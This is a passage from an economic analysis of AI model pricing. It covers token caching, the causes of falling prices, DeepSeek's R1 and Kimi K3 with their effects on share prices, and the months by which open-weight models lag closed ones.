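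Woolf estimates that cache reads account for 96 to 99 percent of spending on coding agents, and so puts the saving even higher, at 70 to 75 percent. At Fable 5's prices, an agent would have to read at least 1,200 cached tokens for every token it writes to reach that share, compared with 100 in the example. The saving depends on this ratio, which varies by job.

With caching, longer tasks can also lower the average price paid per token, even if no seller cuts a price. If the agent works for 200 steps instead of 100, the conversation grows to twice the length, so the agent rereads twice as much per step on average, over twice as many steps. Cached tokens therefore quadruple to 20 million, while written tokens double to 100,000. With cache reads at $1 per million tokens, the bill more than triples, from $7.50 to $25, but the average price per million tokens falls from $1.49 to $1.24.

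Caching probably lowers the average price in Ramp's index. The frontier models that made up 45 percent of its tokens had list prices of $4 or more per million tokens of new input, so an average of 68 cents is hard to reach unless a large share of the tokens were cached. Some of the decline since March may therefore come from longer agent sessions.

The number of tokens a task will use is hard to predict. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a standard chatbot exchange. He also describes a study in which the same software task used up to 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another.

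A task also isn't finished if the answer is wrong. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, trained an open-weight Kimi model further and compared it with Anthropic's Opus on 100 legal tasks. Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that the Kimi model fully passed 15 percent of them for $84 in total, while Opus passed 14 percent for $954. That is $5.60 per passed task for Kimi and about $68 for Opus, a twelvefold difference.

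But somebody has to identify the 15 good answers. If a lawyer spends $50 worth of time checking each answer, both totals rise by $5,000, and a passed task costs $339 with the Kimi model and $425 with Opus. Opus then costs about a quarter more per passed task, rather than twelve times as much. If it had passed 18 tasks, it would have been cheaper. When people's time is the larger expense, a small improvement in the pass rate can be worth more to the customer than a very large cut in token prices.

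### Why prices fell

The argument that commoditization weakens winner-take-all returns depends on thinner margins. The causes of the price decline therefore matter, because a price cut that only passes on lower running costs leaves the leader's margin intact, as in the contract review example.

Open-weight models can help estimate how much of the price decline came from shrinking margins. Gundlach and colleagues assume that competition among the firms selling an open model keeps its price close to the cost of running it. A fall in open-model prices should then reflect better technology. If prices across all models fell faster than open-model prices, the difference roughly measures the effect of shrinking margins.

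They assume that the cost of a given amount of computing hardware falls by 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.4. They attribute the rest of the decline in open-model prices to algorithms. The table shows the yearly factors, which multiply to give the total.

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms, including smaller models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
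| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total yearly decline | 5.3 | 11.7 |

These figures imply that thinner margins alone would have cut the price by 13 percent a year on the science questions and 60 percent a year on the mathematics problems. The gap between the two shows how uncertain the estimate is. The confidence intervals for open models and for all models overlap heavily on both benchmarks, so margins may have contributed nothing. Epoch AI also examined whether shrinking margins were a cause and found no clear evidence that they were.

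The assumption about open models is also questionable. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found that different firms often charge very different prices for the same open model, so some of them probably earn a margin. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by using the cheapest seller's price, but that seller may be losing money. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers and that private credit covers the difference. If so, part of the apparent technical progress in open models is a subsidy, which could end if lenders stop funding the losses.

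Smaller models account for part of the algorithmic gain. A model with fewer parameters needs less computing for each token, and better training lets small models do what only large ones could before. In Epoch AI's data, a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters scores 64 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for 8 cents per million tokens. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 44 percent and cost $60 per million tokens. Another method, mixture of experts, uses only part of a large model for each token. Du cites DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, an 18-fold saving in computing.

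Du finds that hardware explains almost none of the price decline and attributes nearly all of it to a residual, the part that the measured inputs don't explain. Du interprets this residual as better software and model design. But because the data are prices, the residual would also include any cut in margins.

Du also argues that competition replaced technology as the main force in May 2024, when a statistical test finds the sharpest break in the price trend. That date was chosen because it gave the strongest result of the many tested, which makes the break look more certain than it is. The break also doesn't show which force was responsible, since either could make prices fall faster.

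The 2026 price cuts raise the same difficulty. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent without renaming the model or offering customers a new version, so a smaller successor can't explain the cut. OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to run Luna, accepted a thinner margin, or both, and only OpenAI knows how much each contributed. Woolf points out that without the cut, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have offered better quality for the money, which suggests that competition at least decided the timing. Anthropic, by contrast, said it priced Opus 5.5 lower because the model takes less computing to run than the one it replaced.

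### Old capability and new capability

A steep fall in the price of GPT-4's abilities means that rivals caught up with GPT-4 quickly, which limits how long a laboratory can charge extra for an advance. But we can't infer from that fall alone how much the laboratory can charge at first, so new capabilities may still earn a lot even when old ones are cheap.

Suppose a new model brings in $10 million of extra profit in its first month, and this profit then shrinks as fast as the price of the ability does. At Epoch AI's rate for GPT-4's science score, 40-fold a year, the laboratory collects about $38 million in total. At the slower 5.3-fold rate of Gundlach and colleagues, it collects about $77 million. Faster imitation therefore reduces the reward for a single advance if first-month profit stays the same. But if first-month profit rises to $30 million, the laboratory collects about $113 million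 even at the 40-fold rate, more than it did at the slower rate with $10 million. None of the price series includes first-month profit.

Customers' spending at the frontier appears to have grown. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the record-holders were larger and reasoned for longer. Only five to seven models set records on each benchmark, so the rate is very rough. It also measures what customers pay, much of which goes on computing. Watkins says the frontier price resets with each generation. OpenAI's first reasoning model, for example, launched at $60 per million tokens, the same price as GPT-3 at its debut.

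The dollar gap between two leading sellers is a better test. Roytburg reports that between the start of August and early September 2026, the average price Ramp's customers paid OpenAI fell 38 percent, to 48 cents per million tokens, and the average price they paid Anthropic fell 22 percent, to 90 cents. Those declines imply starting prices of about 77 cents and $1.15, so the gap grew from about 38 cents to 42 cents.

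These are averages over what each company's customers bought, not adjusted for quality or the cost of running the models, so the 42 cents doesn't measure Anthropic's extra profit. Kharazian thinks Anthropic probably has some pricing power but that its advantage is shrinking, because OpenAI's lower prices are winning it a growing share of tokens. Still, Anthropic's premium didn't shrink over five weeks in which both companies' tokens became much cheaper.

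## What did DeepSeek's release of January 2025 change?

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, has twice offered a strong model at a small fraction of its rivals' prices. Its V2 model set off a price war in China in May 2024. In January 2025, its R1 model matched OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value in a day. These two episodes and the Chinese release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 give some evidence of how long a leading developer can charge a premium after a good rival appears, and of who loses money when it no longer can.

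### The Chinese price war of May 2024

DeepSeek's V2 model cost 1 yuan, about 14 cents, per million tokens. That was roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, cut its price within five days, but only for an entry-level model. Liang said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model, and that the other technology giants then followed.

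The table combines prices from Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024), KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* and Zheng's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (2024).

| Date in May 2024 | Company | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ByteDance | Doubao Pro at 0.8 yuan per million tokens |
| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long at 0.5 yuan per million tokens, down from 20 |
| 21, four hours later | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free for businesses |
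| 22 | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite free; Hunyuan-Standard down 88% for input and 50% for output |

Liang said that DeepSeek made a small profit at 1 yuan because V2 was cheap to run. Its design stores a conversation in compressed form, which takes 5 to 13 percent of the memory the usual design needs. He hadn't expected the large companies to cut their prices too, since their models cost much more to run, and he thought they were selling at a loss.

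Liang had an interest in describing his competitors this way, but they did have a reason to accept losses. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent rent out cloud computing, and a customer who comes for a cheap model may also rent servers and storage. According to The Star's *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024), Alibaba had already discounted more than 100 cloud services by up to 55 percent that March. The companies also had little revenue at risk. Caixin Global (2024) reported that AI models and generative AI brought in 6.9 percent of Baidu's quarterly cloud revenue.

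In the contract review example, competition couldn't push the price below the follower's running cost. A seller with income from another business can charge less than that, and then even an efficient laboratory may earn nothing from a good model. Le wrote in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market* that the price cuts put pressure on start-ups, most of which had no other business to cover the losses. Liang expected only two or three of China's six other leading model start-ups to survive.

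Du notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released the same month as DeepSeek's V2, cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens. The May 2024 break that Du finds in the price trend therefore can't be due to V2 alone.

### R1 and its price

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It made R1 by further training V3, a general-purpose model it had released the month before. R1 has V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. According to Epoch AI, the model contains groups of 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only eight experts in each group, plus one that handles every token.

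The further training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well. DeepSeek had the model answer each question 16 times, checked the answers automatically, and adjusted the model toward those that scored above the average of the 16. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, reports that accuracy on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this stage. Later stages made the model's reasoning easier to read.

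DeepSeek published 11 scores comparing R1 with OpenAI's o1, and o1 was ahead on six. R1 led narrowly on the mathematics competition, by 79.8 percent to 79.2. o1 led on PhD-level science questions, by 75.7 to 71.5, and by much more on short factual questions, 47.0 to 30.1. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, because labs tend to publish scores that favor their own models, but it judged the two comparable for most uses.

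R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. R1 was also cheaper than models that didn't reason at length, such as GPT-4o, which cost $2.50 and $10.

Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's large markup and doubted that R1 was much cheaper to run than o1. If so, R1 exposed a high margin that OpenAI had been earning while it had few rivals. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also noted that a month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, at a lower price, and they doubted that Google was selling at cost. OpenAI's premium was therefore under pressure before R1, though far fewer people had noticed.

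Unlike Google's model, R1 was open-weight. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, but did not release the training data (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*). The open weights give buyers some protection against price rises that the 2024 discounts didn't. ByteDance was selling Doubao at a loss and could raise the price at any time. If DeepSeek raised R1's price, another firm could download the weights and undercut it, so the price can't stay far above the cost of renting the chips.

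### What the training-cost figures leave out

Much of the excitement about R1 concerned how little it cost to make. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the base model's cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the reasoning stage only later, around the time Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek calculated both costs by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

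| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: first round of reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

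The table covers only the runs that produced the released models. The V3 report states that its figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 paper mentions pilot experiments on a smaller model but gives no cost for them. The table also omits salaries and the cost of assembling a large cluster of chips.

Outside checks support DeepSeek's numbers for the final runs, though some commentators suspected it of understating even those. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size would need about 2.5 million chip hours, against the 2.8 million reported. Epoch AI found the reported hours, if anything, rather high for such a design. It also guessed that the reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later disclosed.

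Patel and colleagues objected to how people used the figure. They compared it to quoting one line from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of R1 either, since the two companies also used the chips for trading, serving customers and other research.

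They also thought that DeepSeek had left the cost of reinforcement learning out of its first R1 paper to hide how many chips it had. The later disclosure gives this little support, since the main runs used only 512 chips, a quarter as many as trained V3, for about 278 hours in total.

V3 was cheap even on a like-for-like basis. Taboga cites Stanford University's AI Index, which estimates that the computing for training runs cost $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3 cost between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth as much. But some of those models were much older, and Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, so part of V3's low cost at the end of 2024 was to be expected.

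How many rivals a leader will face depends on which costs those rivals must pay. A laboratory that has already paid for chips, staff and years of failed experiments can produce a near-frontier model for a few million dollars more. A newcomer must pay for all of that first, while a firm that only wants to sell access to R1 pays nothing for training. R1 therefore added many possible sellers of one model, but it was much weaker evidence that many laboratories could build the next one.

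### What investors inferred about chips

Share prices hardly moved when DeepSeek released R1. They fell a week later, on Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's free assistant passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Taboga finds that Nvidia fell 17.0 percent and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent between the close of trading on 24 January and the close on 27 January, the next trading day.

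Stocks fell across the supply chain for data centers. Vertiv, which builds data center equipment, lost 29.9 percent, and the electricity company Vistra lost 28.3 percent, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025), a Reuters report in The Kathmandu Post. One economist told Reuters that a better and cheaper kind of model could reduce demand for chips, power and large data centers. If a laboratory could train and run a frontier model for a fraction of the expected cost, the reasoning went, then the industry had planned to buy too many chips.

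The timing only partly fits this explanation. The $5.576 million figure had been public since late December, so anyone who thought it meant fewer chip sales could have sold shares a month earlier. Investors may not have noticed or believed the figure until the app became popular, or they may have been reacting to one another.

These share prices are also weak evidence of the reward for having the best model. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose premiums R1 most directly threatened, had no listed shares. Shares in Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, fell only 2.1 percent. Shares in Meta, which built models but made its money from advertising, rose 1.9 percent. Investors were mostly repricing the firms that sell equipment to AI labs.

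### Prices, chip sales and use after R1

The fear about chips proved wrong over the next year and a half. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Four days after the crash, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models had already created enough new demand to affect the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

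Taboga also estimates weekly use on OpenRouter, the marketplace for models. Total use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lost much of their share to open ones, but their use still rose almost 40-fold, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens. OpenRouter was growing over the same period, so these figures overstate the growth of the whole market. They also don't show that R1 caused the growth, since agents and longer reasoning would have raised token use anyway. Still, they show that sales of cheap models can grow very fast without reducing the leaders' sales.

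Prices are the more direct test of the leader's reward. Du compares the input prices of reasoning models with those of other models, quarter by quarter.

| Quarter | Reasoning models, per million tokens | Other models, per million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $15.00 | $0.80 | 18.8 |
| Early 2025 | $0.55 | $1.07 | 0.5 |
| Spring 2025 | $10.00 | $0.43 | 23.4 |

R1 appeared to eliminate the premium for reasoning, but the premium returned within a quarter. Du's figures seem to depend on one or two models each, so a single launch can reverse them. The $15 figure is the price of o1, $0.55 is the price of R1, and $10 is the price Du lists for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. The o3 price is still informative, because OpenAI set it only a third below o1's even though R1 was 96 percent cheaper than o1. OpenAI could do so because o3 was much more capable than R1, and customers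 who wanted the extra capability couldn't get it from DeepSeek.

Du concludes from R1's low price that the original premium came from market power, because no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek made a profit on R1, and Patel and colleagues doubted that it did. Google's even cheaper model is better evidence for Du's conclusion, if they are right that Google was covering its costs.

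### Kimi K3 and its Chinese rivals

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and ranked third behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Moonshot offered a smaller discount than DeepSeek had, as a full set of tests cost only 29 percent less with K3 than with Sol. The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* gives K3 a blended price of $2.30 per million tokens, a record for a Chinese model, compared with 90 cents for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 would be expensive to run even if its weights were free. An analyst cited in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) said that running it well takes racks of Nvidia hardware that cost $4 million to $6 million each.

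Taboga compares how share prices moved around the two releases, measuring the July movement from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July. OpenAI and Anthropic were still unlisted, so Taboga uses futures contracts on them that traded on cryptocurrency exchanges.

| | R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
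| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

Broad indices fell almost equally after R1 and K3, but the heaviest losses moved from chipmakers to Chinese laboratories. Taboga's explanation is that investors learned about the cost of producing AI from R1, whereas K3 showed them that another credible supplier had arrived at the existing price. Zhipu and MiniMax were the most exposed to this new competitor because they sold similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent also build models, but they have cloud, shopping, games and advertising businesses as well.

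These figures are raw price changes, with no adjustment for how the shares would have moved anyway, and Taboga doesn't present them as estimates of what the releases caused. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July, the war between the United States and Iran had also flared up again, and investors were selling semiconductor shares, which Fortune (2026) reported had begun before K3 appeared. Some of the other news may have pushed prices up, so the figures aren't an upper limit on the effect either.

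Zhipu's loss of 35.1 percent since 15 July depends heavily on the choice of dates. China AI Dispatch's *The Repricing* reports that the shares fell 28.5 percent on 17 July, so they must also have fallen about 9 percent on 16 July. But Moonshot released K3 in the early hours of 17 July, Chinese time, so Hong Kong investors made those earlier sales before they could have seen the model. The figure also excludes Monday 20 July, when the shares fell another 19.6 percent.

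Zhipu also had its own troubles. China AI Dispatch's figures imply that it had already lost nearly half of its June value before K3 came out. Some of its early investors became free to sell 25.7 million shares on 8 July, according to *From scarcity to execution* on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site.

Taboga also has no January 2025 share price for Zhipu, which listed only in January 2026, or for MiniMax. R1 may therefore have hurt such laboratories as badly as K3 did without any visible fall in share prices. The smaller fall in Nvidia's shares is a real difference between the two episodes, but the contrast between Chinese laboratories in 2025 and 2026 may only reflect which companies investors could trade.

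### How long a lead lasts, and who pays when it ends

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek roughly matched it four months later. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led open-weight models for even less time. Fortune (2026) dates it to June, and K3 overtook it in mid-July. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which passed K3 within days.

A rival can match a model much faster than it can take the leader's customers. In the week Moonshot released K3, demand was so high that the company ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers. As in Kreps and Scheinkman's example, a rival that can't serve more customers puts little pressure on the leader's price. Prices across the industry fell that month, but Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* described Anthropic as the clearest holdout, still charging a premium for its best models.

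The episodes therefore support only part of the hopeful argument's third step. They suggest that the premium for a particular capability can come under pressure within months. But OpenAI restored its premium by releasing a better model, so there is still a reward for being best, though a laboratory has to stay ahead to keep it.

The losses fell mainly on laboratories that had been overtaken and had no other business, though percentages exaggerate this somewhat. Zhipu lost about $38 billion over two days, while Alphabet's 6.5 percent fall would come to more than $160 billion even at its early 2025 value of $2.5 trillion. But Alphabet could absorb the loss, and much of it may have had nothing to do with K3. For a company like Zhipu, falling from first to second among open models threatened most of what investors had been paying for. The risk of losing so much value along with a narrow lead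 gives such laboratories a strong reason to keep up.

It is harder to say whether the winner's prize was equally large. At its peak Zhipu was worth about $128 billion on yearly revenue of $106 million, so investors must have expected leadership to bring in far more money later. After K3 overtook it, Zhipu was still worth about $53 billion, while Moonshot, the new leader, was reportedly seeking a listing at about $30 billion. If investors had expected as much from the new leader as they had from the old one, Moonshot should have been worth more than Zhipu. The lower figure suggests that they had come to doubt how long any such lead would last, although the valuation a private company seeks isn't strictly comparable with the price of a volatile listed share.

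## How close are open-weight models to the best closed ones?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed model publicly available at the start of December. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer gap in cybersecurity. The gap limits how long a laboratory can charge extra for a new ability, because anyone with the hardware can sell that ability once an open model has it.

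### Months and points

Raschka measures the gap in time by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since.

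The gap in points compares scores on the same day. The two measures can disagree, as the leading models on 3 December show.

| Model | Score | Points behind | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed) | 368 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open) | 337 | 31 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open) | 323 | 45 | 177 |

Closed models improve in jumps, so they took 93 days to gain the first 31 points and 84 days to gain the next 14. When a new flagship comes out, the gap in points widens immediately but the gap in days stays the same. Then, until another model is released, only the gap in days grows.

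If progress speeds up, a steady lag in months can also mean a growing difference in what buyers get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, the best closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If closed models improved twice as fast, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks three times as long.

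The measured gap depends even more on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public test data, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and public questions can leak into training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

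Barry's cybersecurity estimate is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a seven-month gap on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. On its general index, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

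| What the test measures | Source | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | 7 months |
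| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Anthropic, for example, gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but their estimate of the gap is slightly shorter than Barry's. Open developers also test models privately before release, but including private models on both sides would probably widen the gap.

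The gap between models on sale matters most for prices, since a laboratory can't charge for a model that nobody can buy. A reserve of stronger models would still help a closed laboratory respond to a rival. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than Kimi K3, within days of K3's release. Taboga mentions speculation that American laboratories keep trained models ready for such moments, though no public evidence confirms it.

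### The gap since 2024

By Raschka's measure, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. These lags show no steady trend.

Other measures do show trends, but some show the gap narrowing and others show it widening. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted the weeks until an open model matched each leading closed one on GPQA, the test of PhD-level science questions. The average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 in the first half of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on another general index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and later fell to 2–3.5 months. But *How far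 behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap also grew slightly, from three months (about 7 points) in October 2025 to four months (8 points) in 2026.

Some of the disagreement comes from where the trends start. V3 came out only a month before R1, but a trend that starts with V3 shows open models catching up, while one that starts with R1 may not. Extending such trends is risky. In mid-2026 Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a post on a company blog, fitted a line to the lags on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

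If open models stay a few months behind instead of catching up, each new closed model has a period in which no open model can do the same work, which makes a large difference to the leader's reward. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a "state of perpetual catch-up", in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it too.

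How much of the market this protects depends on how many buyers need the newest abilities. Mozilla says that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of businesses' queries and OpenAI or Anthropic to handle the rest. The investor was guessing and had money at stake, but the split resembles the earlier example of ninety letters and ten securities trades, where the leader earned almost all its profit from the trades.

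### One model, many sellers

Price competition between closed models requires at least two laboratories with similar models, and a follower may prefer to keep its price high. A developer that releases its weights can't keep the price high, because other firms can sell access to the same model. Suppose an open model costs 20 cents per million tokens to run, and its developer charges 60 cents. Another firm, called a host, can download the weights, rent the same chips and charge 40 cents, and a second host can charge 25 cents. Hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, so competition pushes the price toward 20 cents even if only one laboratory could have built the model.

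As in the contract review example, a closed laboratory can then charge a buyer at most 20 cents plus whatever its model's better quality is worth to that buyer. The open model limits the price even if the buyer doesn't choose it, as long as the buyer could use it.

Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts selling DeepSeek's V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listed sellers, including branches of Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but all five charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. OpenRouter adds to the pressure on hosts of open models to cut prices, because by default it sends more requests to cheaper hosts.

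Most open models on OpenRouter cost less than $1 per million tokens, and many cost less than 10 cents. Models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the number of hosts accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in price (correlation −0.23). A model's size, which affects the cost of running it, probably matters more. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, so they don't always charge the same price for the same model. Nagle and Yue used each model's lowest price but found that the median gave similar results, because prices differed much less between hosts than between open and closed models.

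The cap also takes effect only once other firms can get the weights. Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, so at first no other host could undercut it or serve the customers it had to turn away.

### Why most buyers paid more in 2025

In the summer of 2025, tokens from open models on OpenRouter cost an average of 23 cents per million, while tokens from closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million, about eight times as much. (Nagle and Yue also calculate the ratio another way and get six to one.) The open models that people used scored about 90 percent as high on GPQA as the closed ones. Yet closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens and brought in about 96 percent of revenue.

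An open model that scores 90 percent as high as a closed one can still be much less useful. If the closed model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the open one gets 72, the open model makes 28 mistakes instead of 20, or 40 percent more. A customer who has to find and correct those mistakes may be willing to pay eight times as much for the closed model's tokens.

But some buyers paid more for a model with lower scores. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75 percent to 67) and on a coding test (52 percent to 46). Qwen cost 18 cents per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Across all models with the necessary data, Nagle and Yue estimate that open models were used 63 to 88 percent less than closed ones with similar prices and scores.

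They then calculated how much buyers could have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for a cheaper open model that scored higher on a given benchmark. If there was one, they calculated the savings from moving all of the closed model's tokens to it. Moving a million tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen 235B, for example, would save $1.82. Overall, switching would have reduced total spending by 57 to 80 percent, with a median of about 71 percent, depending on the benchmark and on which open model they picked when several qualified.

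To estimate savings across the whole market, they started with a survey-based estimate that businesses spent $8.6 billion on model access in the first half of 2025. Assuming exponential growth, they projected $35.1 billion for the full year. Seventy-one percent of that is about $24.8 billion, the source of the widely quoted $25 billion in forgone savings. With other estimates of market size and savings, the total ranged from $20 billion to $48 billion.

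The $25 billion is better understood as a measure of unexplained spending than as money that buyers wasted. The calculation assumes that a model with a higher score on one benchmark is at least as good for everything a customer does. As Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, the calculation also leaves out the cost of switching models. Nagle and Yue add that buyers could have saved some of this money by moving to newer, cheaper closed models.

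They also calculated the reverse case, in which open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole market. Cheap closed models, such as the smallest versions of Google's Gemini, were good substitutes for many open ones, so competition among closed laboratories was already holding down the price of everyday abilities in 2025. But the calculation assumes that closed models' prices would have stayed the same, and they might have been higher without open rivals.

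### The reversal of 2026

Buyers on OpenRouter began to behave very differently in 2026. Taboga estimates weekly use separately for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and for all other models.

| Week beginning | Four laboratories' closed models | All other models | Four laboratories' share |
|---|---|---|---|
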